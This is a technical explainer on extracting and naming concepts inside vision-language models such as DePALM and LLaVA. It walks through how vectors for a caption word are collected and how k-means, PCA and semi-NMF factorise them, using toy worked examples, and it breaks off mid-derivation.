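# Finding and naming concepts inside vision-language models with k-means, PCA and sparse dictionaries

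## What a concept is inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. It can caption photographs, and over a large photo collection it will write the word "dog" thousands of times. Each time, the model holds a vector for that word, a list of a few thousand numbers that differs from one photograph to the next. Concept extraction methods split such vectors into a small set of shared components. The aim here is to learn what the model represents about a dog beyond the word "dog".

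In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) took 3,693 photographs that a model had captioned with "dog" and split the vectors into 20 components. One component responded to black dogs and another to brown ones. Others responded to puppies, dogs at play, dogs next to cats, and hot dogs. They call their method CoX-LMM and each component a concept. LMM (large multimodal model) and MLLM are other names for a vision-language model. A concept here is a vector that a procedure has produced. A person gives it a label, such as "black dog", after looking at the images and words that go with it.

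### From image to caption

The model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors. A connector, usually a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the format the language model takes as input. The language model then generates text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The connector's output vectors are in the same input sequence as these embeddings, so researchers call them visual tokens.

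Parekh and colleagues mostly studied DePALM, a captioning model that joins the image encoder CLIP to OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its connector compresses each image into 10 visual tokens. They repeated the work on LLaVA, which uses the language model Vicuna-7B and 576 visual tokens, one for each cell of a 24 by 24 grid over the image. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) worked mainly on LLaVA in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. OPT-6.7B and Vicuna-7B date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind the language models of late 2026. For interpretation, it matters that DePALM's training changed only the connector, while LLaVA's language model was also trained on images.

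To write a caption, the language model receives the visual tokens, then a marker for the beginning of the sentence. (LLaVA also receives a text instruction.) It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and runs again, until it picks the token that ends the sentence. In "The dog is running", the model predicts "dog" from the vector at the position of "The", the latest input token. Parekh and colleagues study this vector.

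The language model seems to process image content with its ordinary text-processing weights, without the connector having fully translated the picture into words. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, fed images, video, audio and text to language models that had been trained only on text. They found that visual and text tokens stayed in separate, narrow regions of the vector space at every layer, with no complete translation of one into the other. But the weights that mattered most for one set of questions about images overlapped by 65% with those for plain caption text, nearly as much as the 69% overlap with those for a second set of image questions.

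### The residual stream and the vocabulary logits

A transformer, the type of network behind all these language models, keeps one running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it:

next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

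or, for position *p* and layer *l*,

h(l+1, p) = h(l, p) + a(l, p) + m(l, p)

The attention term *a* brings in information from position *p* and the positions before it. The MLP term *m* comes from a small feed-forward network that works on a single position, after attention has added its term. (Real models also rescale the vector before each of these steps, which the equation leaves out.) Because every layer only adds to the vector, the state at a deep layer is the original embedding plus all the attention and MLP terms up to that layer. Parekh and colleagues chose this running vector over the separate *a* and *m* terms for this reason.

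Attention carries information from the photograph into the vector for "dog". Visual tokens come first in the sequence, so information passes from them to the later words but not back. Parekh and colleagues used this asymmetry in a small side experiment. They found 1,752 images in which the deep-layer vector at some visual token already had "dog" as its highest-scoring word. Several of the concepts they extracted from those visual tokens looked much like the ones from the caption word. The comparison was by eye, but it suggests that the model partly sorts dogs into kinds before it writes anything.

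Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's vector space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect any one of the 4,096 coordinates, such as number 1,207, to mean "black". A researcher has to look for directions that combine many coordinates.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row, the unembedding vector, for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact form, in which a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the context's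 vector and the token's unembedding vector.

A toy example with three coordinates instead of 4,096 makes this concrete. Suppose that four photographs give these vectors for the word "dog":

| Coordinate | Plain dog | Black dog | Puppy | Black puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| black | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| puppy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with unembedding rows dog (1, 0, 0), black (0, 1, 0), white (0, −1, 0) and puppy (0, 0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the black dog's vector gives logits of 10 for "dog", 4 for "black", −4 for "white" and 0 for "puppy". After softmax, the probability of "dog" is 99.7%, compared with 99.99% for the plain dog. The model writes "dog" both times, so someone who reads only the captions cannot tell the two cases apart, even though their vectors differ by 4 units along one coordinate.

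### The linear assumption

In the toy example, "black" has its own direction by construction, but the equation for the residual stream doesn't guarantee the same in a real model. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. For a yes-or-no attribute, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* states this as a test, in which a direction represents the attribute if adding some of it to the vector makes the attribute more probable. In the toy example, adding (0, 4, 0) to the vector for either non-black dog raises the logit of "black" by 4.

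In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since researchers have found features with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form has a lot of support, but evidence that one feature is linear in one model is not evidence about other features or other models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a feature is linear has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature are stated.

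Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how it is defined. One example is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could read from the model whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model encoded the board state linearly, but not in the terms a human observer would pick first. Similarly, a model might divide up dogs by something other than colour and age.

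There are also mathematical arguments for linearity, though Lee and colleagues note that the main ones cover only the final layer before unembedding. Parekh and colleagues take most of their vectors from that layer, so this limitation matters less for their work. But the proofs concern features that form pairs or hierarchies of words, such as king and queen or mammal and animal, and don't directly cover "long-haired dog" in a model that has been shown a photograph. I would not rely much on the theory here, and the evidence for these concepts has to come mostly from tests on the concepts themselves.

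A linear space can also hold far more features than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a layer represents linearly from features that can also be decoded linearly. Even when both conditions hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. So when Parekh and colleagues settle on 20 concepts for "dog", they are choosing a level of detail rather than counting everything the model knows about dogs.

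### Writing the vectors as a dictionary

Put the vectors for the chosen word side by side, one column per image, and they form a representation matrix Z. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

Z ≈ UV

Z has B rows and M columns, where B is the width of the residual stream and M the number of images. U, the concept dictionary, has B rows and K columns, and each column is one concept vector. V has K rows and M columns. Each of its entries is an activation, the amount of one concept in one image. Read one column at a time, the formula says that the vector for image *j* is roughly a weighted sum of the concepts:

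z_j ≈ v_1j u_1 + v_2j u_2 + … + v_Kj u_K

For "dog" in DePALM, B is 4,096, M is 3,693 and K is 20. Z then contains about 15 million numbers, while U and V together contain about 156,000, roughly 1% as many. This compression makes the result readable, because a person can inspect 20 concepts, but it also means the product of U and V can only approximate Z.

Three concepts fit the four toy images exactly: (10, 0, 0) for dog, (0, 4, 0) for black and (0, 0, 2) for puppy. The black puppy is the sum of all three. A dictionary made of the plain dog, the black dog and the puppy also fits exactly, since the black puppy is the black dog plus the puppy minus the plain dog. Papers use the word "concept" both for a direction, like "black" in the first dictionary, which can be added to any dog, and for a point, like "black dog" in the second, which is where images of that kind lie in the space.

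This problem is general because, for any invertible K by K matrix R, the dictionary UR with activations R⁻¹V gives the same product as U with V. A good fit alone therefore cannot show which dictionary is right. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) treats this as a basic limit on discovering concepts without labels. Methods get around it by adding constraints. For instance, banning negative activations rules out the second toy dictionary, which needs "minus the plain dog". The researcher's choice of constraint therefore determines a good deal of what the concepts look like.

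### How the approach developed

Early work instead started with a human idea and found a vector for it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept by collecting examples, say 30 pictures of striped things. They ran these and a set of random pictures through an image classifier, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the dividing plane is the concept activation vector. They then measured the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raised the "zebra" score. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results.

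The weakness is that someone has to think of the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that step with a method called ACE. It cuts images of one class into segments, groups the segments' activations with k-means clustering, and discards outliers. Each cluster is a concept, and its centre serves as the concept vector. People correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with human-labelled concepts. ACE also found concepts that few users would have thought to ask about. For example, the players' jerseys were the most important concept for recognising basketball pictures, ahead of the ball.

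Ghorbani and colleagues admitted that they had no precise definition of a concept. Instead, they required that a concept's examples be meaningful on their own, resemble each other, and matter to the prediction. Later researchers have not improved much on this.

Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, which is awkward for a picture that shows several things at once. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each image crop as a sum of several concepts. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced the label were dirt and ski pants, the kind people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

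Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, then showed that these automatic methods solve one problem, known as dictionary learning. All of them minimise the squared difference between the activations and a product of two matrices, and they differ in the constraints they place on those matrices. Rocchi and colleagues have since extended this view to methods that learn from human labels. The letters change from paper to paper, which is a real trap for anyone reading them together:

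| Work | Formula | Concept dictionary | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, *CRAFT* | A ≈ UWᵀ | W | U |
| Fel and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach* | A ≈ UVᵀ | V | U |
| Parekh and colleagues | Z ≈ UV | U | V |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Z ≈ UV | U | V |
| Rocchi and colleagues | A ≈ ZD | D | Z |

ACE and CRAFT explained image classifiers, whose concept vectors can be interpreted only through pictures. Parekh and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language models. Their concept vectors come from the residual stream and have the same format as the vectors that W_U turns into words, so they can be interpreted through words as well.

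The earlier methods also scored how much each concept matters to the model's output. Parekh and colleagues deliberately skip this step because they aim to understand the representation. Their dictionary describes what the vector for "dog" contains, and a concept can be clearly present in that vector without affecting what the model writes next.

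## Collecting one vector per image for a chosen word

The factorisation Z ≈ UV needs a matrix Z to work on, and building that matrix takes most of the computing time. The chosen word, such as "dog", is the target token. Parekh and colleagues go from a collection of captioned photographs to Z in five steps:

1. Let the model caption each image.
2. Keep an image only if the target token appears both in the model's caption and in a caption that a person wrote.
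3. Find the first place in the model's caption where it outputs the target token.
4. Copy the residual-stream vector that led to this output, at a chosen layer.
5. Store the vector as one column of Z.

The model's weights stay as they are, and nobody has to label anything beyond the captions that came with the photographs.

### Which images go in

The photographs come from COCO, a public dataset with about 120,000 training images and 5,000 test images, each with five captions by human annotators. For a target token *t*, the selected set is

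X = {X_i : t ∈ f(X_i) and t ∈ y_i}

where f(X_i) is the model's caption for image *i* and y_i is the human one. The method can't do without the first condition, because a caption without "dog" has no position to take a vector from. The second condition is optional, and Parekh and colleagues add it to make the concepts easier to interpret from their images. The formula has one human caption per image while COCO has five, so anyone repeating the work must decide whether one mention in five is enough.

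For DePALM, these numbers of images pass:

| | Dog | Train | Cat | Bus | Cake | Bear | Car | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,693 | 3,317 | 3,277 | 2,382 | 1,733 | 1,529 | 1,329 | 837 |
| Test images | 161 | 147 | 167 | 91 | 86 | 55 | 79 | 44 |

The training images for "dog" are about 3% of the collection. Their matrix Z has 4,096 rows and takes up about 60 megabytes at four bytes per number. The test images are kept out of Z and used to check whether the finished concepts also fit new photographs. Test images quickly become scarce for rarer words. When Parekh and colleagues extended the work to 30 more nouns, they required at least 40 test images for each.

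For a word with about 3,000 training images, the full DePALM analysis took 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics card, mostly to load the data and model and extract the vectors. Extraction from LLaVA took about 90 minutes on a larger card, or 1.8 seconds per image, probably mostly because LLaVA uses many more visual tokens. The DePALM figure almost certainly doesn't include captioning all 120,000 images. Checking the human captions first and running the model only on the images that pass gives the same result with much less computation.

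### Predicting a word and reading it

"The vector for 'dog'" is an ambiguous phrase. A language model has one position per input token, and at each position it predicts the token that comes next:

| Input at this position | Output from this position |
|---|---|
| start marker | The |
| The | dog |
| dog | is |
| is | running |
| running | end marker |

The word "dog" appears twice, once as an output and once as an input. Parekh and colleagues take the vector from the row where "dog" is the output. At layer 0, that vector is the embedding of "The". In the next row, "dog" is the input, so the vector starts as the embedding of "dog", but the model uses it to predict "is".

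In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tracked how the vector at a word's position shifts from matching that word to matching the next one in three text-only models from 2024. They multiplied the vector at each layer by the unembedding matrix to see which words scored highest. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the vectors matched the input word in the early layers, matched nothing sensible in the middle, and began to match the next word at around layer 17. In a passage where "chord" comes just before "into", the vector at "chord" decoded to "chord" up to layer 9, to "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and to "into" from layer 18 onwards. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same shift at other depths.

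The shift towards the next word is clearer for some words than for others. One position earlier, where the input was "musical" and the next word was "chord", the late layers decoded to "instrument", a plausible continuation but not the one in the text. This problem doesn't arise in CoX-LMM, because the target token is the model's own output.

A late layer suits the vector at the position that predicts the chosen word. At layer 31, the vector at "The" already points towards "dog", while the vector at "dog" points mostly towards whatever follows. At an early layer, the vector at the word itself would be the better choice. Parekh and colleagues chose a deep layer because the words and images of a concept begin to match only around layers 20 to 25 in DePALM. They describe layer 31 as the last one before the unembedding, which fits a count from 0 to 31. But their equations number the embedding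 as state 0 and the state that goes to the unembedding as state 32, so it's easy to be off by one when reproducing the work.

An experiment by Khayatan and colleagues supports the choice of position. They added a vector to LLaVA's residual stream to change its answers to questions about images, for instance from "white" to "black". Adding it only at the positions of the generated words had little effect. The change worked once they also added it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of the answer.

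Because the vector is used to predict the next word, other words that score high in it may be alternatives to "dog". A caption that starts with "A" could continue with "dog", "black" or "small", so a high score for "black" may mean that "A black dog" was a close alternative to "A dog". The score still provides information about the photograph, since "black" should score low for a white dog.

When a caption does contain "A black dog", the vector that predicts "dog" is at the position of "black" and began as the embedding of that word. Lys and colleagues suspect that such remnants of the input persist into the late layers and interfere with prediction. Small models that they trained to weaken the residual path did slightly better on text benchmarks (33.5 against 33.0 on LAMBADA, for example), which is weak evidence for this. If they are right, a "black dog" concept could come partly from the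 word the model has just written. Parekh and colleagues don't measure how much. One could test this by keeping only the captions in which "a" comes directly before "dog" and checking whether the concept is still there.

### What the selection leaves out

The two conditions sort the photographs into four groups, and only one of them goes into Z:

| | Human caption has "dog" | Human caption lacks "dog" |
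|---|---|---|
| Model's caption has "dog" | In Z | Left out: hallucinated dogs, and real dogs the annotators skipped |
| Model's caption lacks "dog" | Left out: missed dogs, and dogs under another name | Left out: everything else, including dogs that nobody mentions |

The rule compares tokens without checking what is in the photograph. Applied literally, it rejects a caption that contains only "puppy" or "dogs", since these are normally different tokens from "dog". The "puppy" concept in DePALM therefore comes from photographs of puppies that the model captioned with the word "dog".

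Parekh and colleagues report only how many images they kept after filtering. Khayatan and colleagues report the counts before and after filtering for a related case, which uses a group of words instead of a single target token. In their part of COCO, 954 human captions contained a neutral word for a person, such as "person", "child" or "adult". LLaVA also used a neutral word for only 198 of these images, or 21%. Qwen2-VL and Idefics2, two other open models from 2024, did so for 30% and 24%. For gendered words such as "man" and "girl", the three models' shares were between 61% and 78%. The filter can therefore remove most of the relevant images, and it keeps only those where the model's choice of words agrees with the annotators'.

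Losing images can also change which concepts fit. Suppose the annotator of the fourth toy photograph wrote "a black puppy asleep". The photograph fails the second condition, so Z keeps only the columns for the plain dog, the black dog and the puppy. With all four columns, the ban on negative activations ruled out a dictionary made of those three points. With three columns, that dictionary works, because each photograph is one of its points, with an activation of 1. The data no longer give a reason to prefer separate directions for "black" and "puppy" over a list of kinds of dog.

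Leaving out hallucinated dogs is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know why a model makes mistakes. If a captioning model tends to output "dog" for photographs of piled blankets, Z has no vectors from those photographs, and the dictionary is unlikely to have a concept for them. Dropping the second condition would include them but make the concepts harder to interpret. A researcher can also compute an existing dictionary's activations for a hallucinated dog, since that step only requires the model to have output the word. The activations then describe the mistake in terms of concepts learned from correct captions.

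Missed dogs are harder to recover, because the model never outputs the word. The same goes for a dog in the background of a wedding photograph, which the model may well represent without mentioning. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a selection that doesn't depend on captions. For a concept such as "cat", the researchers assemble pairs of images with and without it, record the residual stream at the last input token, and average the differences:

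v = average of [h(image with cat) − h(image without cat)]

Their concepts include visual styles, emotions and abstract ideas, which short captions often omit. But as in the early work of Kim and colleagues, someone has to name the concept and supply the image pairs, so this approach can't discover concepts that nobody thought to test for.

### Hot dogs and words of several tokens

A photograph of a hot dog meets both conditions, because the model and the annotator both write "hot dog", and the second token is "dog". Parekh and colleagues leave these photographs in, so their dictionary has a hot dog concept. Khayatan and colleagues found two hot dog concepts in a similar dictionary of 20 concepts for "dog".

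Separating hot dogs from dogs is a reassuring but easy check that any useful method should pass. The photographs look nothing alike, and the vector for the food comes from the position where the input is "hot". A researcher interested only in the animal could remove captions that contain "hot dog" before building Z.

For a target with several tokens, such as "traffic light", "cell phone" or "stop sign", Parekh and colleagues search the human captions for the complete phrase. They then take the vector for the last token of the phrase's first occurrence in the model's caption. For "traffic light", this is the vector that predicts "light", at the position where the input is "traffic". They reason that this vector can combine information from the earlier tokens, and their dictionaries were about as good as those for single tokens. Khayatan and colleagues include "traffic light" and "cell phone"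 among 14 targets in their work on fine-tuning.

Parekh and colleagues say that other choices may work too, and newer research on text-only models suggests that the last token isn't always the natural one. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a readout of single words from an internal vector ranks "black" eighth, although the vector represents "black hole". The researchers use such first tokens as clues to generate candidate phrases, then derive a vector for each candidate and compare it with the original. If a model represents a whole phrase before it writes the first word, the vector that predicts "traffic" may already contain most of the information about the traffic light. It would also not be influenced by the word "traffic" as an input.

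### Vectors from the image positions

For their side experiment on visual tokens, Parekh and colleagues started from the same selected images and took the vector at the first visual token that decoded to "dog". Of the 3,693 images, 1,752 (47%) had such a token. For the other 53%, the model still wrote "dog" even though none of the 10 visual tokens decoded to it.

They name six concepts from this second dictionary that resemble concepts from the caption word. The text the model writes can't affect the visual tokens, so the preceding word in the caption can't fully explain those six. The experiment still excludes dogs that the captions don't mention, because it begins with images whose captions contain the word. Running the same search over all of COCO would find some of them.

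Collecting one vector per image is convenient because all columns of Z have equal weight and a researcher can pair the columns of two versions of a model, image by image. But a photograph of a black dog chasing a brown one contributes a single vector for both animals, and if the caption mentions "dog" twice, the second mention is lost. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* instead allows more than one vector per image.

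In this 2026 study, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sparse combination of entries from a large dictionary. They feed it the activations at all 576 image patches and at every text token. For the 3,693 "dog" photographs, the patches alone would give more than two million vectors. Such a collection records where in the image something appears and doesn't depend on the model naming it, but many of the vectors would describe things other than the dog, such as grass and sofas.

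### Several words in one matrix

A dictionary for "dog" can't show what dogs and cats have in common, which Parekh and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The simplest remedy is to put the vectors for several target tokens into the same matrix Z. In their work on gender bias, Khayatan and colleagues build one matrix for eight gendered words ("man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "gentleman", "lady", "male" and "female") and another for eight neutral ones, then extract five concepts from each.

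Pooling vectors from several words changes what the concepts are likely to represent. In a late layer, each vector points strongly towards the word it predicts, so the difference between "man" and "girl" may be larger than any difference among the photographs of men. With only five concepts for eight words, some concepts may do little more than separate one word from another, which is useful for replacing gendered words with neutral ones. A single target token is better for finding out what a model represents about a dog beyond the word "dog", because every column of Z then shares that word.

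## How k-means, PCA and semi-NMF split the vectors into concepts

K-means, PCA and semi-NMF each split Z into a concept dictionary U and activations V, and all three try to make the same quantity small:

‖Z − UV‖²

This is the sum of squared differences over all entries of the two matrices. Many pairs of matrices do equally well on it, as the earlier toy dictionaries showed, so each method adds conditions of its own:

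| Method | Conditions | Meaning of an activation |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each column of V contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The image belongs to this cluster |
| PCA | The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles; Z has its mean removed first | How far the image lies from the average, in either direction |
| Semi-NMF, as in CoX-LMM | V has no negative entries and a penalty on its sum; no column of U is longer than 1 | How much of the concept the image contains |

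Parekh and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and semi-NMF on the same vectors, using the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. The four toy photographs illustrate how the methods differ. Each photograph's vector has three coordinates, which stand for dog, black and puppy. The plain dog is (10, 0, 0), the black dog (10, 4, 0), the puppy (10, 0, 2) and the black puppy (10, 4, 2).

### K-means

K-means divides the vectors into K groups and uses the average of each group, its centroid, as a concept. If c(j) is the group of image *j*, the method minimises

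Σ_j ‖z_j − u_c(j)‖²

which is the squared error above for a V that only records group membership. The default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.k_means* is Lloyd's algorithm. It starts from K provisional centroids and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each vector to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of its vectors.

K-means stops when the groups no longer change. It always reaches this point because neither step can raise the error. But the resulting division may not be the best one, according to lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne.

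For the toy photographs and K = 2, the best division is by colour:

| | Plain dog | Black dog | Puppy | Black puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid (10, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centroid (10, 4, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the photographs by colour puts each one 1 unit from its centroid, for a total squared error of 4. Dividing them by age would give centroids (10, 2, 0) and (10, 2, 2), with each photograph 2 units away and a total squared error of 16. Colour gives the lower error because it moves these vectors by 4 units, while age moves them by only 2. K-means tends to separate whatever moves the vectors most, which may not be what a person would find most interesting.

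Age is now lost, because the plain dog and the puppy have identical activations. The product UV gives (10, 0, 1) for both, which is halfway between their vectors and matches neither. With K = 3, k-means can split one of the two pairs, and the error drops to 2 whichever it splits. With K = 4, every photograph has its own cluster and the error is 0. The activations then distinguish all four dogs, but they don't show that the black dog and the black puppy share a colour.

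Using a separate cluster for every combination also quickly becomes impractical. Ten independent yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and k-means would need a centroid for each. A dictionary that adds concepts together could cover the same photographs with eleven concepts, one for each attribute and one for the dog.

The two centroids are also very similar. Both are mostly "dog", and their cosine similarity is 0.93, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. This is probably why the k-means concepts of Parekh and colleagues share so many of their highest-scoring words.

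### PCA

Principal component analysis describes each vector by how it differs from the average. If *m* is the mean of all the columns of Z, the method subtracts *m* from every column and then minimises

‖(Z − m) − UV‖² subject to UᵀU = I

The condition UᵀU = I means that the concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The first concept is the direction along which the data vectors vary most. Each later concept is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation, gives all these directions at once, so PCA doesn't need a starting guess or repeated steps.

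The mean of the toy photographs is (10, 2, 1). PCA then finds a colour axis, (0, 1, 0), and an age axis, (0, 0, 1):

| | Plain dog | Black dog | Puppy | Black puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour axis | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Age axis | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean plus these two components reconstructs every photograph exactly. Colour alone accounts for 16 of the 20 units of squared distance from the mean, or 80%. PCA looks clearly better on this example, because k-means needed four centroids for an exact fit and its activations didn't show what the photographs had in common.

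The sign of each axis is arbitrary. The colour axis could just as well be (0, −1, 0), with −2 for the two black dogs and 2 for the others, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. So someone has to look at the images to learn what a positive activation means. The two ends of an axis can also stand for different things. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts about the chatbot, handles this by computing half as many components as the number of features needed and counting each direction of a component as a separate feature.

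The two axes don't capture the word "dog", because it is the same in all four photographs and subtracting the mean removed it. Fel and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a dog's head may matter a great deal to a classifier but not vary among pictures of dogs. For a single target token the loss is less serious, and may even help, since the aim is to find what the vectors contain beyond the word. Parekh and colleagues write the constraint for PCA without mentioning a mean, but scikit-learn's *PCA* subtracts one automatically. Without that step, the first toy direction would be about (0.97, 0.20, 0.10), which is nearly the direction of the average dog vector.

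The right angles between PCA's axes are a more serious problem. In the toy data, colour and age vary independently, so PCA separates them cleanly. Suppose the black puppy drops out, as in the earlier example where its human caption lacked the word "dog". The only black dog in the three remaining photographs is an adult, so colour and age are correlated. The axes turn to about (0, 0.96, −0.29) and (0, 0.29, 0.96). The first now means "black and rather grown-up", and neither axis captures only colour or only age. Real photographs contain many such correlations. For example, dogs that run are usually outdoors, so PCA would tend to put "running" and "outdoors" partly on the same axis.

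### Why ordinary NMF does not fit

Non-negative matrix factorisation, the method used in CRAFT, restricts both U and V to non-negative numbers. Concepts can then only add to each other, which makes them easier to read as parts of a whole. The method suits many image classifiers because their last layers often set negative values to zero.

The residual stream has no such step, so its vectors contain both positive and negative numbers. If the toy photographs included a white dog with the vector (10, −4, 0), a product of two non-negative matrices could get no closer to −4 than 0, because it has no negative entries. That leaves a squared error of at least 16 for this one photograph. Shifting or splitting the numbers would remove the negative values, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this may distort the structure of the space.

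Semi-NMF requires the activations to be non-negative but allows the concept vectors to have negative entries. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, derived it from k-means, where centroids can have entries of either sign but each activation is 0 or 1. Semi-NMF lets the activations take any non-negative value, so its best fit is at least as good as that of k-means, and an image can belong to several concepts at once, in different amounts.

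PCA puts black and white dogs at opposite ends of one colour concept. Semi-NMF can't give the white dog a negative weight on the black concept, so it needs a concept vector that points the other way, such as (0, −1, 0). Black and white become two concepts, each with its own photographs, which is closer to how a person would list them.

### The semi-NMF objective in CoX-LMM

Parekh and colleagues expected only a few concepts to be present in any one photograph, so they added a penalty on the activations:

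minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁ subject to V ≥ 0 and ‖u_k‖ ≤ 1 for every *k*

The L1 norm ‖V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in V, which equals the sum of all activations because none of them is negative. The weight λ sets the penalty per unit of activation, and they used λ = 1 throughout. The limit on the length of the concept vectors is necessary because otherwise one could make every concept vector ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the product.

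Their algorithm is coordinate descent, which changes one number at a time while holding the others fixed. Take one photograph with vector *z*, and let *r* be what remains of *z* after subtracting the contributions of all concepts except *k*. The best value for the activation of concept *k* is then

v_k = max(0, (u_k · r − λ/2) / ‖u_k‖²)

The algorithm measures how much of the remainder points along the concept, subtracts a fixed amount, and replaces a negative result with zero. For the black puppy, suppose the dog and puppy concepts already account for their coordinates. The remainder is (0, 4, 0), and with λ = 1 the concept (0, 1, 0) has an activation of 3.5. For the plain dog, the formula gives max(0, −0.5), which is 0. The subtraction makes many activations exactly zero rather than just small. The algorithm alternates between updating the activations and the concept vectors.

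Anyone who reproduces this should check the constants, because *sklearn.decomposition.DictionaryLearning*, the class that Parekh and colleagues used, halves the squared error in its objective and the equation in their paper does not. A penalty weight of 1 in the software therefore corresponds to λ = 2 in the equation. Scikit-learn also swaps the paper's letters, using U for the activations and V for the dictionary.

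The effect of λ also depends on the magnitude of the vectors. If all the numbers in Z were ten times larger, the squared error would grow a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so the same λ would have much less effect. Parekh and colleagues used λ = 1 for both DePALM and LLaVA. The vectors of the two language models may well differ in magnitude, and if they do, the penalty was not equally strong in both.

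Ding and colleagues have no penalty and use a different algorithm. In the notation used here, they alternate between two updates:

U ← ZVᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹

V ← V × √[ ((UᵀZ)⁺ + (UᵀU)⁻V) / ((UᵀZ)⁻ + (UᵀU)⁺V) ]

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of a matrix, both written with non-negative numbers. The multiplication, division and square root in the update for V are applied entry by entry. The update for U is the ordinary least-squares solution. The update for V multiplies each activation by a non-negative factor, so no activation can turn negative. The researchers show that neither update increases the error, and they needed about 100 rounds.

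In a small worked example, a 5 by 7 matrix with two concepts, the unconstrained optimum had an error of 0.27940. Semi-NMF, which bans negative activations, had almost the same error, 0.27944. But its concept vectors were far from the k-means centroids, even though both methods sorted the seven columns into the same two groups. Ding and colleagues also describe convex NMF, a stricter version in which each concept must be a weighted average of actual data vectors. Its error was higher, at 0.30877, and its concepts were close to the centroids. Convex NMF might suit a researcher who wants both graded activations and concepts that resemble real photographs.

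In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used the same updates on three text-only language models, among them Llama-3.1-8B. They factorised activations from inside the MLP, not the residual stream, and made the concept vectors sparse by keeping only the largest entries of each. In CoX-LMM the concept activations are sparse instead, so each photograph has few concepts but each concept may use all 4,096 coordinates. More than 75% of Shafran and colleagues' features responded more strongly to new sentences about their supposed subjects than to neutral sentences.

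### What the penalty rewards

A natural dictionary for the toy photographs has three concept vectors of length 1: dog (1, 0, 0), black (0, 1, 0) and puppy (0, 0, 1). Papers on dictionary learning call such vectors atoms. The black puppy is then

(10, 4, 2) = 10 dog + 4 black + 2 puppy

This dictionary need not minimise the CoX-LMM objective, even though all its activations are non-negative, its fit is exact, and its concepts are the ones a person would choose. The L1 penalty for the black puppy is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. A single atom in the direction of this photograph's vector, (10, 4, 2) divided by its length, also fits it exactly, with one activation and therefore a lower penalty of √120, or about 10.95.

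This is true for any vector. If z = Σ v_k u_k and no atom is longer than 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖z‖ ≤ Σ v_k‖u_k‖ ≤ Σ v_k

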